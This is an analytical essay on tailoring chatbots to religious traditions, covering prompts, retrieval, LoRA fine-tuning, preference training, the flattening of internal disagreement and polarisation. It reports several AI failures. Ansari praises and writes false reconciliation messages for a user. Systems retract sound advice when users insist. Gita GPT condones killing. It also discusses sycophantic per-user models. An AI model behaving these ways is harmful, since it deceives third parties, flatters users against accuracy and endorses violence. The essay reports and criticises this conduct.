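Fanar-Sadiq handles disagreement better in its inheritance calculator. When the schools divide an estate differently, it shows the results side by side, for example the Hanafi shares and those of the majority. Abbas and colleagues describe nothing similar for questions about worship, where they only instruct the model to acknowledge uncertainty if its sources conflict. They also settled some disputes themselves. Muslims owe zakat, the obligatory alms, once their wealth passes a threshold, which can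 be set by the price of gold or of silver. The zakat calculator uses the lower threshold, following scholars who think this is better for the poor. Abbas and colleagues call their sources curated but don't name the people who approve them.

Retrieval and the calculators together raise scores. Fanar-Sadiq got 65.4% right on one set of open questions, against 48.2% for its underlying model, and 65.1% against 44.5% on a set of fatwa-style questions. The competing models had no search tools, so comparisons with them are weak evidence of which model is better. None of the published scores is broken down by school, so they don't measure how often a Maliki would get a Maliki answer.

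### Why multiple-choice scores run higher

The same results show that multiple-choice scores alone can mislead anyone choosing a model. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, scored between 84% and 96% on the three multiple-choice tests, but only 57% and 67% on the two open-ended ones.

Guessing explains part of the gap. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options will score about 70%. In multiple choice, the model also only has to recognise the right answer, and it can rule out options that are badly worded or absurd. With an open question, it has to produce the ruling itself, including any conditions, and one mistaken detail can make the whole answer wrong. Abbas and colleagues also gave the models two worked examples before the multiple-choice questions and none before the open ones. The tests cover different subjects too, so the gap doesn't reflect format alone.

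People ask chatbots open questions, so the lower scores are the better guide to the answers they will get, provided the answer key follows the user's school.

### Who builds the library

Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot from the company Longbeard, draws on a growing library of documents. Religion News Service reported that the chatbot's information was limited to official church documents. In 2024, the US bishops' conference (USCCB) reported in *Catholic chat bot* that the library held more than 5,700 documents of the Church's teaching authority (the magisterium) and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy. By July 2025 it held 27,000 documents, according to The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025), and Longbeard claimed up to 100,000 users a month. The prayer app Hallow also includes the chatbot, Quartz reports.

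The library limits what the software retrieves, but not what the underlying model has learned. Twenty-seven thousand documents are far too few to teach a model to write fluently, so this one must also have learned from a great deal of text that no Catholic authority chose. Father Michael Baggot, a bioethicist in Rome, argues in National Catholic Register's *Magisterium AI* that the restricted database makes false answers much less likely. That is plausible, but he isn't neutral. On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI* introduces him as a member of the product's scholarly advisory board.

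Catholicism suits this method because the Church ranks its own documents, but the library still has to reflect that ranking. China Christian Daily's *Magisterium AI vs Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a priest listed filtering documents and ranking them by authority and date among the remaining problems. For example, the Church's 1917 code of law banned cremation and the 1983 code allows it, so a search that ignores dates could return either rule. Longbeard curates the library with its advisers' help. Its founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, says in Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* that the product has no teaching authority. But whoever selects and ranks the documents still influences which teaching a user sees.

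A single congregation can also supply the library. Gloo's *Our AI Models* says that the company keeps each church's material separate, so one church's sermons don't appear in another's answers. Gloo's *AI for Christ* describes how Concordia Lutheran Church supplied its "Ask Anything" videos for what Gloo calls the first Lutheran GPT. Lutheran churches disagree on some questions, such as ordaining women, so a name that identified the congregation, such as "Concordia GPT", would be more accurate.

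A model can misuse even a good library of sources. Gloo warns its customers that retrieval reduces fabrication but doesn't check that a quoted sentence is in the sources. Kadous and Olsen found a subtler failure in Ansari, an Islamic assistant that combines retrieval with its own instructions. A user wanted to reconcile two estranged brothers by falsely telling each that the other had said kind things about him. Ansari found a genuine hadith that permits a benevolent untruth to make peace, called the plan "highly praised" and wrote the false messages. The judging models gave this response the lowest possible score.

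Ansari runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so Kadous and Olsen could measure what its extra software adds. When the user's faith was unstated, Ansari scored +0.48 and plain Gemini scored −0.26. When both received the one-page guide, plain Gemini scored +0.70 and Ansari +0.66. Retrieval helped with some exact rulings on ritual, such as the obligation to pray at dawn, but its errors roughly cancelled the gain. Ansari also inherited the base model's weaknesses, and both systems' scores fell by about 0.6 when a user insisted. Adding one instruction, not to retract sound advice because the user is upset or insistent, raised Ansari from +0.48 to +0.84. Good instructions may therefore help more than a large library for everyday counsel. Retrieval should help most with questions that have an exact legal answer, like the one about the funeral prayer.

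### Further training on the community's texts

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The software runs the model on chosen texts and adjusts its weights (the numbers set in training) to make each next word in those texts more likely. One training example could pair the man's question with the sentence "The Maliki school does not prescribe this prayer." After enough such examples, the model would give Maliki rulings even if nobody mentioned the school.

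Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the weights and trains a small add-on. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix *W* that the developer wants to adapt, LoRA learns two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, and the model then uses:

*W* + (α/*r*) × *BA*

Here *r*, the rank, is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and α sets how strongly the add-on counts. A *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With *r* = 8, *A* and *B* together hold 65,536, or 0.4% of that. A developer can keep one base model plus a small file for each school, and load the Maliki file when a Maliki user asks a question.

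Abbas and colleagues trained an add-on of rank 8 for one job in Fanar-Sadiq, turning questions about the Quran into database queries. After 48,000 training examples, the adapted model got 77% of counting questions (such as how many verses a section has) right without any examples in the prompt. The general Fanar model got 51%. This is weak evidence that an add-on could teach a school of law, because writing queries is a single skill with a fixed form, while Maliki law has thousands of separate rulings.

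Gloo has fine-tuned models for Christianity as a whole. Gloo (2025) said that it copied open models from companies such as Meta and Mistral to its own servers and trained them further on "values-aligned" data. *China’s Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models in Christian values* (The Star, 2025) reports that Gloo later built Christian models on DeepSeek, a Chinese open model, including KALLM (Kingdom Aligned Large Language Model). Gloo runs the training, though it says each organisation can control the values its model upholds. It also says it uses no unfiltered web data, but this can only be true of its own stage of training, since DeepSeek had already been trained on web data.

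Pat Gelsinger, Gloo's executive chair, wrote that no other model tested came close to Gloo's own in alignment with Christian worldviews. Gloo built both the model and the test, so the claim needs outside confirmation, preferably from a test that scores denominations separately. Gloo's newer service relies less on its own models. According to Gloo, it offers more than 160 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and customers can use them with the tradition setting. The setting works with a new model on the day it comes out, whereas fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new base model.

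Fine-tuning has other drawbacks. A fine-tuned model has no page to cite unless the developer also adds retrieval. A scholar who finds a wrong ruling can't delete it from the weights, so the developer must correct the data and train the model again. A model tuned to give Maliki answers by default will also give them to a Shafi'i, and further training can narrow the range of views it expresses. Elmahjub and colleagues nevertheless favor training on large collections of Islamic legal texts. Their results show that the models lack exact knowledge, but they tested neither this training nor retrieval, which might supply the same texts for less money.

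### Training on members' preferences

The last method uses members' comparisons of answers instead of texts. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which of two answers they would choose and gives every answer a score. The developer then trains the chatbot to maximise:

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In the first term, *x* is a question, *y* is the chatbot's answer, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score, an estimate of how much the community would like that answer. E means the average over many questions and answers. In the second term, π₀ is the base model and π is the model in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities for different answers have drifted from π₀'s, and is zero if nothing has changed. The number β controls how strongly drift is penalized. Without this penalty, the model could learn to give strange answers that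 the reward model scores highly but no member would like, or lose abilities that the comparisons didn't cover.

In the best possible solution, each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β), its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the base model gives the man in Marseille the Maliki answer, "not prescribed", 30% of the time and "prescribed" 70% of the time, and that members prefer the Maliki answer in 73% of comparisons. In the usual reward model, this corresponds to a difference in reward of 1. The trained model then gives the Maliki answer 34% of the time with β = 5, 54% with β = 1, and 96% with β = 0.25. At that last setting, it answers "prescribed" only 4% of the time, although members preferred that answer in 27% of comparisons.

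The larger problem is that members' preferences can differ from their school's law. A mourner may well prefer an answer that lets him pray for his uncle. If enough raters share that preference, the "Maliki" model will learn to please them with the Shafi'i ruling. A panel of Maliki jurists would avoid this, but the model would then learn from the school's scholars rather than the wider community. The developer has to decide whose approval counts before collecting any comparisons. The method also needs many comparisons, which a small denomination may struggle to provide. The makers of the products described here advertise prompts, libraries and fine-tuning on selected texts, not training on members' preferences.

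### The case for tailoring

The simplest argument for tailoring is accuracy. The man in Marseille asked about his own obligations, and a ruling correct for a Shafi'i is wrong for him. The same applies to advice that never mentions doctrine. In Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026), Nick Skytland of Gloo says that models give financial advice aimed at saving money or maximising profit, while many churches also teach generosity and charitable giving. A churchgoer who asks for help with a budget may want it to include donations to the church.

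The evidence for this argument is much better for whole religions than for their subdivisions. In JaleesBench, telling a model that the user is a practising Muslim clearly improved most systems' advice by Islamic standards. FiqhQA shows that models still make many errors when the school is named. Neither study tests all four methods on the same school's questions, and a Maliki organisation would need that comparison before spending money on one of them.

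Another argument for tailoring is self-determination. A community has a stronger claim than a technology company to decide what people hear in its name, and tailoring lets it do so. But the decisions are usually made by a smaller group or one person, such as an administrator in Equip or a company and its advisers in Magisterium AI. A Baptist congregation that votes on its statement of doctrine and then uploads it comes fairly close to governing itself, though a member who disagrees with the statement gets the same posts as everyone else.

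Tailoring can also give people better reasons to trust an answer. If the chatbot attributes its answer to the Maliki school and cites a manual, the man can check it with his imam. Elmahjub and colleagues report that Malaysian scholars recommend that AI systems either name the school they follow or present answers from several sources. But a confident "Maliki" ruling from a model that gets a quarter of them wrong may do more harm than a vague one. Critics of Magisterium AI also fear that a platform for a single religion will divide people further.

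### Limits on tailoring

Most proposals let communities tailor a model only within limits. *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes three tiers. Law sets the first, which nobody may override. The organisation that provides the model sets the second, and users adjust the third within the limits of the other two. A Maliki setting for prayer would belong in the third tier, or in the second if a mosque ran the service. Gloo's system similarly runs safety checks before and after each request, whatever tradition the customer has chosen.

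A model tailored to one tradition still needs an outer limit on what it says. Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* reports that Gita GPT, a chatbot trained on Hindu scripture, condoned killing for the sake of one's dharma, or duty, and quoted the Bhagavad Gita in support. Few Hindus would accept that as their tradition's advice, and a rule against encouraging murder would take nothing away from their community.

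Other rules would conflict with a community's teachings. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, even to save their own lives. A rule that the model must always urge life-saving treatment would override one of their best-known teachings, but a model without the rule might contribute to someone's death. A developer could require the model to state the medical risk accurately and leave the decision to the adult patient, though this also puts one value, informed choice, ahead of others. Safety rules are easiest to defend when they protect people who haven't agreed to the risk, such as a Witness's child.

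Religious authorities have also proposed limits, some stricter than any company's. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, Nahdatul Ulama in Indonesia prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to vet what AI produces on religious matters. Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot uses only fatwas that scholars have already verified and connects the user to a living scholar when those fatwas don't cover a question. A Maliki version could answer the man in Marseille directly, because the ruling on prayer for the absent dead is centuries old. If he then asked whether a prayer over a live video link from the cemetery would count, it would have to connect him to a scholar.

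## Does tailoring erase disagreement inside the community?

A chatbot that answers as a Maliki still has to choose between positions on which Malikis disagree. Some Malikis pray with their arms at their sides and others fold them, and both can appeal to Malik ibn Anas, the founder of the school. An early record of his rulings reports that he disliked folded arms in obligatory prayers, but his own collection of hadith includes a report in favor of them. If a developer tunes the model towards the more common practice, a Maliki who folds his arms may read that his school doesn't fold them. This is an example of flattening, or replacing a group's range of views with a single typical one.

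### Why scoring by agreement favors the majority

Suppose that 60% of a chatbot's Maliki users keep their arms at their sides and 40% fold them. The developer scores the model by how often its answer agrees with that of a randomly chosen user. If the model gives the majority's answer a fraction *q* of the time, its score is:

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

As in the example of the four Sunni schools, always giving the majority's answer (*q* = 1) scores higher than answering in the same proportions as the users (*q* = 0.6), here 60% against 52%. The score rises as the model gives the minority's answer less often, so a developer who uses it to pick the best version of a model will pick one that never gives that answer. Even if users divide 51 to 49, always giving the majority's answer scores slightly higher than answering in proportion.

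Ordinary next-word training doesn't have this flaw. For each example, the training software penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If the model gives the majority's answer probability *q*, the average penalty over these users' answers is −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*), which reaches its minimum of 0.67 at *q* = 0.6. A model that gives the majority's answer a probability of 99% has an average penalty of 1.85, because the penalty is large for every user who folds his arms. So a model tuned on a fair sample of members' answers should learn the 60/40 split.

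The model can lose the split afterwards. A chatbot's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. This model would give the majority's answer 60% of the time at temperature 1, 69% of the time at 0.5, and always at 0. Training on members' preferences can exaggerate a majority in the same way, as in the funeral prayer example.

### Tuning models on survey answers

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured how fine-tuning affects the variety of models' answers. They fine-tuned six open models on data from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The training data were the answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries to 31 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religious attendance. They then described other respondents to the models by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and had the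 models answer as those people.

They scored the results in two ways. Alignment is how closely a model's answer matches the real person's, with partial credit for near misses on ordered scales. Diversity is how much the answers differ between personas from different countries. Tuning raised alignment by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. It also cut the diversity of every model to below 11, against 37.9 for the real respondents. These are the figures before and after tuning on all 14 countries:

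| Model | Diversity | Most common human answer chosen (%) | Different answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 41 → 48 | 2.5 → 1.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 41 → 58 | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 42 → 57 | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 41 → 56 | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 39 → 52 | 2.4 → 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40 → 55 | 2.6 → 1.2 |
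| Real respondents | 37.9 | 50 | 3.6 |

The last column shows the flattening most plainly. After tuning, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 gave nearly every persona the same answer to a question.

The researchers' explanation is that tuned models anchor to the majority, but the third column fits this less well. They write that the tuned models exceed the human rate of 49.98%, but three of the 12 tuned models are below it. The 12 include a second version of each model, tuned without the American and Australian data. A model that always gave the most common answer would score 100%, and none of the 12 scores above 58%. Gemma-2 settled on one answer per question, but about half the time it wasn't the most common one.

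One question was how much people trust those of another nationality. Most respondents (53.8%) chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models always answered "do not trust very much", which 26.9% of people chose. Zhang, Xu and Zhang see this as a cautious middle option that is close to most people's answers. But under their scoring rule, always answering "trust somewhat" would score about 80 out of 100, while the models' answer scores about 74. Tuning made these models' answers uniform without reliably making them match the majority's, so people in the majority can be poorly represented too.

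The study provides less evidence about disagreement within one community, because its diversity score only compares personas from different countries. The human score also includes disagreement unrelated to country. If two countries both divide 60/40 on a yes-or-no question, a person from one will disagree with a person from the other 48% of the time, so the human diversity score is 48 even though the countries answer identically overall. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, where a model that had learned the 60/40 split perfectly would score 0. Part of the gap between the models and the humans may therefore come from the temperature setting. Tuning clearly contributed too, because the untuned models scored between 17 and 32 at the same temperature. But some of that variety was probably error, since the untuned models matched real people less well.

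The researchers suggest that fine-tuning squeezes cultural knowledge into a small part of the network, but say they haven't shown this to be the cause. There may be a simpler reason. A person's age, class and region predict their opinions only weakly, so a model's best single guess is the same for nearly everybody.

The study's closest example of an internal minority is a group of Nigerians whose answers the models matched especially badly. Qwen2.5's alignment with them fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after tuning. The paper presents this as a failure across model families, but three of the six models matched this group better when tuned on all 14 countries. All six got worse only when the researchers left out the American and Australian data, and it isn't obvious why that would reduce alignment with this group.

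The models were also small and answered only multiple-choice questions, and the researchers tested only fine-tuning. A more direct test would be to fine-tune a large model on one denomination, ask it the same open-ended question several hundred times at an ordinary sampling temperature, and compare its answers with a survey of the denomination's members.

### How much do people in one group differ?

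Flattening a group's views does more harm the more its members disagree. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose the best of four answers. For most requests, one answer leaned towards traditional values and another towards secular values, or one leaned towards security and another towards self-expression. A third answer was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

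The mix of preferences was much the same in all five countries. Within each country, people's average choices spread across all four combinations of values. Tuning a model to Italians as a group on requests like these could therefore erase a lot of disagreement among Italians while teaching the model little that is specific to them.

The spread is less certain than the similarity between countries. In the main analysis, the researchers left out every case where a person chose Llama's default answer, and Americans chose it 61% of the time. That leaves about three choices per American on each pair of values. A person who picks at random three times has a 30% chance of landing in the top or bottom quarter of the scale, so some of the apparent traditionalists may have no settled leaning. It would help to know whether people who choose traditional answers to half of the requests also do so on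 the other half. The country averages are much more reliable because each one is based on thousands of people.

The researchers also gave the requests to 21 models. Almost all the English answers were secular and self-expressive, and they covered only 41% of the human scores. That figure has the same weakness, and the many people who chose Llama's answer were presumably content with it.

The similarity between countries may not extend to doctrine. The researchers think it reflects the everyday subject matter, because people in different countries do give different answers to survey questions about God or abortion. Baptists and Catholics would likewise differ more about baptism than about how to talk to their mothers. Developers therefore have reason to tune a model on the questions that divide the denominations, and to be wary of giving it a "Baptist" opinion about everything else.

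The same study found that training on members' preferences can miss a minority altogether, because members can only choose between the answers they see. Developers usually get those answers by asking a model the same question several times. Only 15% of sets of four answers produced this way included a traditional answer. When the researchers instead asked a model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. They then trained models towards each set of values. Models trained on the ordinary answers did little better than the originals, but those trained on the varied answers won roughly 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn, not what people want.

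Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the second method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people compared the answers, so a developer can see where they disagreed. A church that collects its own comparisons should use the same method and also have several people judge the answers to each request. If every answer its members see opposes ordaining women, the data can't show that some of them support it.

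### Groups as other people describe them

A test can also reward models for ignoring disagreement within a community. Keleg criticises the Arabic Cultural Value Alignment benchmark, a set of more than 8,000 true-or-false statements written by an OpenAI model. Researchers have used it to measure how well models fit "the Arabic culture". According to the answer key, it is false that men and women can sit together in cafes in Arabic culture, and true that Arabs consider Islam an integral part of their cultural identity. But men and women do sit together in cafes in Beirut and Tunis, and the second statement leaves out Arab Christians. A model can only get full marks by treating Arabs as more alike than they are. Keleg points out that adding "most Arabs" would make the second statement more accurate, and this would be easy to do throughout such a test.

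Models understate the variety within groups even without tuning. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked four models to speak as members of 16 American groups, such as Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. They asked open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today, and compared the models' answers with those of 3,200 people. The models' answers varied less on nearly every measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three points of a five-point scale in 100 answers. When asked to speak as a non-binary person, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Real participants gave more varied answers, and one used both "he" and "they".

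At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began to produce nonsense, but its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did. The models date from 2023, and none of the groups is religious, but the method suits the problem better than multiple choice does.

Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which they say rewards the more likely output. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) make a similar argument in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. This can't be the whole explanation, because, as the 60/40 example shows, next-word training rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data. But those are the proportions in text, and people who mention a group by name are often outsiders describing what they think is typical of it. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this when they asked some participants to answer as members of groups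 they didn't belong to. For several groups, the models' answers resembled these imitations more than they resembled the real members' answers. When GPT-4 gave an opinion on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it began by saying that it couldn't see the crowds at the border.

If this is right, the label in the prompt causes part of the problem, because a model told to answer "as a Baptist" may produce what other people think Baptists say. Sermons and debates by Baptists should help, as long as the developer doesn't take them all from one side.

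### Minorities within minorities

Political philosophers argued about a similar problem in the 1990s. Some wanted states to give cultural minorities special rights, such as control over their own family law. Critics replied that those rights would strengthen the most powerful people in each minority at the expense of the rest. Leslie Green's chapter *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1995) called the people at risk internal minorities. These are people within a community who dissent from its dominant position or are disadvantaged by it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) lists religious dissenters, sexual minorities, women and children as examples. It adds that a group's leaders may exaggerate the group's unity to strengthen their case with outsiders. A church's leaders may do the same when a developer asks them for the church's position.

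In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, Okin (1998) argues that defenders of group rights pay too little attention to differences within a group and to private life, where much of the inequality between men and women occurs. Religious and cultural minorities often most want control over marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, and those rules affect women more than men. The division of work at home also helps determine who has time to take part in public decisions, including decisions about the rules. She notes that male elites around the world often defend restrictions on women by saying "But this is our culture".

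Her argument applies directly to tuning. Men wrote nearly all the classical manuals of Islamic law, and men hold the teaching offices of the Catholic Church. A model tuned on their texts can report the rules on divorce accurately and still present men's conclusions as what "Muslims" or "Catholics" think. But reporting official rules isn't always flattening. A Catholic chatbot that says Catholic teaching forbids contraception is correct, and it flattens Catholics only if it adds, or lets the user assume, that they all agree.

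The analogy with group rights has limits too. A court that applies a religious community's family law can decide who gets the children, while a chatbot can only give advice. Churches have also published one-sided catechisms for centuries without ending their internal arguments. But a catechism leaves many questions open. In *Rights of Exit* (1998), Green cites the legal scholar Denise Réaume's observation that the standards of most such groups are somewhat vague, which gives members room to dissent. A chatbot will answer almost any question and is seldom vague. If a church has never ruled on whether a woman may lead a Bible study for men, its chatbot may give a ruling anyway, and members may mistake it for the church's.

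Outsiders have accidentally made a community's rules rigid before. Green describes a Canadian case about Indigenous women who lost their status when they married outside the group. There was evidence that this rule came from a statute, Canada's Indian Act, and that membership had traditionally been more fluid.

Alasdair MacIntyre's account of tradition suggests that tailoring also loses the arguments within a tradition. In *After Virtue* (1981), he calls a living tradition "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", and part of that argument is about what the tradition is for. On this view, someone who knows all the current Maliki rulings but none of the disputes behind them has missed much of what it is to be a Maliki. Parekh gives a modern example in *Varied Moral World*, a reply to Okin. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands chose to wear the headscarf, partly to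 reassure their conservative parents and partly to show the boys at school how they wished to be treated. He describes this as using the tradition's resources "both to change and to preserve it". A model that explains the headscarf only as a religious duty, or only as a sign of subordination, would leave out these girls' reasons for wearing it.

MacIntyre's point has limits. Someone with five minutes until prayer who wants to know how to hold his arms doesn't need a history of the dispute, but it would help him to know that the dispute exists.

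### Can a dissenter just switch models?

Chandran Kukathas responds to worries about internal minorities by arguing that people must be free to leave. In *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he starts from everyone's equal right to be free. In his view, groups have no rights of their own, but they may run their affairs as they like as long as members can leave. He accepts some harsh consequences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as willing to tolerate communities that "bring up children unschooled and illiterate".

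Kukathas's critics doubt that people can always leave. Green asks whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that the group's members need no right except the right to leave. He mentions two Hutterites, members of a Christian group that holds property in common, who sued for a share of the assets after their colony expelled them. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Okin argues that women usually find it harder to leave than men, because they often have less schooling and marry younger. Norton agrees with much of Kukathas's position in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), but thinks that exit must be a real option and that this requires everyone to be educated.

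Leaving a chatbot is far easier than leaving a colony. A woman who belongs to a church that doesn't ordain women, and who dislikes what its chatbot tells her about preaching, can open another in seconds. She loses no property and needn't tell her family. If the worry is only that she will get advice she doesn't want, Kukathas's reply works better for chatbots than for colonies.

It works less well in other respects. She has to know that there is something to look for, and a flattened model hides that. If it never mentions that 40% of her church would ordain women, she may conclude that she is alone. The alternatives may not suit her either. A general chatbot might tell her to follow her own ambitions when she wanted an argument from Scripture to put to her pastor. Some people can't choose, such as a child whose school allows only one chatbot. In *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), Kukathas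 himself says that a right of exit depends on the status of the person leaving and on the society they would enter.

She also remains in the church after switching models. Her parents and her pastor still use its chatbot, which continues to present the church as united. If enough people like her switch, the chatbot may become more one-sided. Suppose 60% of the members oppose ordaining women, 40% support it, and half of the supporters stop using the chatbot. The remaining users are then 75% opposed and 25% in favor. If the developer relies on their feedback, the score of a model that gives only the majority's view will rise from 60% to 75%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

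### Where should the splitting stop?

Another solution is to give the dissenters a model of their own, but they have dissenters too. A Maliki model fails the Malikis who fold their arms, and a model for those Malikis may fail the women among them. Keleg and his colleagues once described quoting films as part of Arabic culture, based on two Egyptian examples. He now says it is unclear whether other Arab countries, or even all communities in Egypt, share the habit. Okin has a related complaint that communitarians, the philosophers who put the community before the individual, are often vague about what should happen when one level of community conflicts with another.

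Dividing a community into smaller and smaller groups soon leaves too little data for each. Four schools of law, 22 Arab countries, two sexes and three age groups make 528 combinations. Even if all 3,603 people who contributed to Community Alignment were Sunni Arabs, there would be fewer than seven per combination on average. Taken to its limit, this division produces a separate model for every individual. Such a model would be sycophantic, even if it used religious vocabulary. It would always agree with its user, so it couldn't tell him when his tradition disagrees with him, which is one of the reasons for having a tradition.

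One sensible rule is to split a group only where the dividing line follows the disagreement. Suppose a church divides 60/40 overall and has two regions of equal size. If one region divides 90/10 and the other 30/70, a separate model for each region, giving the local majority's view, would match 80% of members, compared with 60% for a single model. If both regions divide 60/40, separate models would still match only 60%. The five countries in the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues look much more like the second case. Even where the rule works, it has a drawback. Dissenters in the first region go from being part of a 40% minority to being a 10% minority, so there is even less reason to include their view in the region's model.

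A developer could instead stop at groups that have their own texts and authorities, as the four schools do. This is practical because such groups can supply material and correct mistakes. But it favors dissenters who have already organised, and many dissenters never do. Okin observes that women, gays and lesbians don't generally see themselves as having their own culture, in the sense of a separate way of life. A Catholic woman who disagrees with her bishop about divorce usually wants to remain a Catholic, so dividing Catholics into smaller denominations will never produce a model for her.

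Wherever the developer stops dividing the community, some disagreement will remain within each group, and the model will have to mention it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Caitlin Tom of how national museums in Canada and the United States represent indigenous peoples. One of her principles is that an exhibition should make room for a group's own disputes about what its identity means. A chatbot can do this more easily than a museum. A Maliki who folds his arms in prayer doesn't need a separate model if the one he has mentions that other Malikis do the same, and explains why.

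## Does tailoring deepen polarisation?

Suppose a Catholic woman and her Baptist son-in-law disagree about whether to baptise the new baby, and each asks a chatbot. If they use the same one, they will probably get similar answers to argue about. If she uses a Catholic assistant and he uses a Baptist one, both may end up with better reasons for what they already thought, and perhaps a lower opinion of each other.

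Ideological polarisation, a growing distance between groups' opinions, is a separate harm from affective polarisation, a growing dislike between groups. Most research on chatbots and polarisation concerns politics, where distance is itself a problem because the parties have to share a government. Catholics and Baptists run separate churches, and nobody expects them to compromise on baptism. An assistant that helped the woman understand Catholic teaching better would succeed by her church's standards, but few Catholics would want it to teach her to despise Baptists as well.

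### How it could happen

People may choose a model that shares their views. A Baptist who picks a Baptist assistant no longer sees answers he might have disliked. This matters even if his opinions don't change, because he hears less from the other side.

The model may also agree with whoever is using it, which is called sycophancy. This differs from tailoring, because an assistant that follows Baptist teaching will sometimes have to tell a Baptist user that he is wrong. But a developer who tells the model what users believe also gives it the information it needs to flatter them.

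If an assistant presents a group's official position as the view of all its members, those with milder views may adopt it, and the groups can move further apart. The son-in-law may privately think that baptising a baby does no harm. If his assistant answers from a strict statement of doctrine, he may conclude that a proper Baptist would stay away from the ceremony.

Finally, people may lose their shared reference points. Two relatives who read the same encyclopedia article on baptism can disagree about baptism and still accept the article's account of what each church teaches. With separate assistants, they may disagree about those teachings too. Even a single chatbot may not give them a common account, because chatbots, unlike search engines, adapt their answers to earlier turns in the conversation (*AI Pandering*, 2026).

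### A simple model

A small calculation shows how much depends on where the assistants stand. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Two groups have average positions of −2 and +2 on some scale, so the gap between them is 4. In each round, every member moves 10% of the way towards the position of his or her assistant. After *n* rounds, someone who started at *x* and uses an assistant at *a* stands at:

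*a* + (*x* − *a*) × 0.9ⁿ

After ten rounds, 0.9ⁿ is about 0.35, so everyone has covered about 65% of the distance to their assistant.

| Assistants | Group averages after ten rounds | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| One shared, at 0 | −0.7 and +0.7 | 1.4 |
| One shared, at −2 | −2.0 and −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Separate, at −2 and +2 | −2.0 and +2.0 | 4.0 |
| Separate, at −4 and +4 | −3.3 and +3.3 | 6.6 |
| Separate, at 0 and +4 | −0.7 and +3.3 | 4.0 |
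| One shared, always 1 point further out than its user | −3.0 and +3.0 | 6.0 |

Separate assistants widen the gap between groups only if their positions are more extreme than their own groups' averages. But even assistants that match those averages leave the groups much further apart than a shared assistant at 0 would, so whether tailoring deepens polarisation depends on what people would otherwise have used.

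The second row shows a limitation of the measure. A shared assistant that takes the first group's side closes the gap exactly as much as a neutral one, but it moves only the second group. If a general chatbot leaned towards Catholic teaching and Baptists gradually came to accept that teaching, polarisation would fall, but Baptists would have good reason to complain.

In the fifth row, the second group has left the shared assistant for a hardline one, which cancels the whole benefit of the first group's moderation. In the last row, the developer does no tailoring. One model serves everybody, but it gives each user a slightly stronger version of their own opinion.

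There is some evidence that putting the separate assistants at −4 and +4 is realistic. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to answer as a typical Republican or a typical Democrat and gave it six questions about green consumption, scored from 1 to 5. Real Republicans averaged 3.73 and real Democrats 4.15, a gap of 0.42. The Republican bot scored 3.08 and the Democratic one 4.58, a gap of 1.49. The bots were three and a half times as far apart as the people they represented, whereas the assistants in the fourth row are only twice as far apart as their groups. These bots had only a short prompt. A denominational assistant with a good library should describe its church's doctrine more accurately, but official doctrine can be stricter than what members believe.

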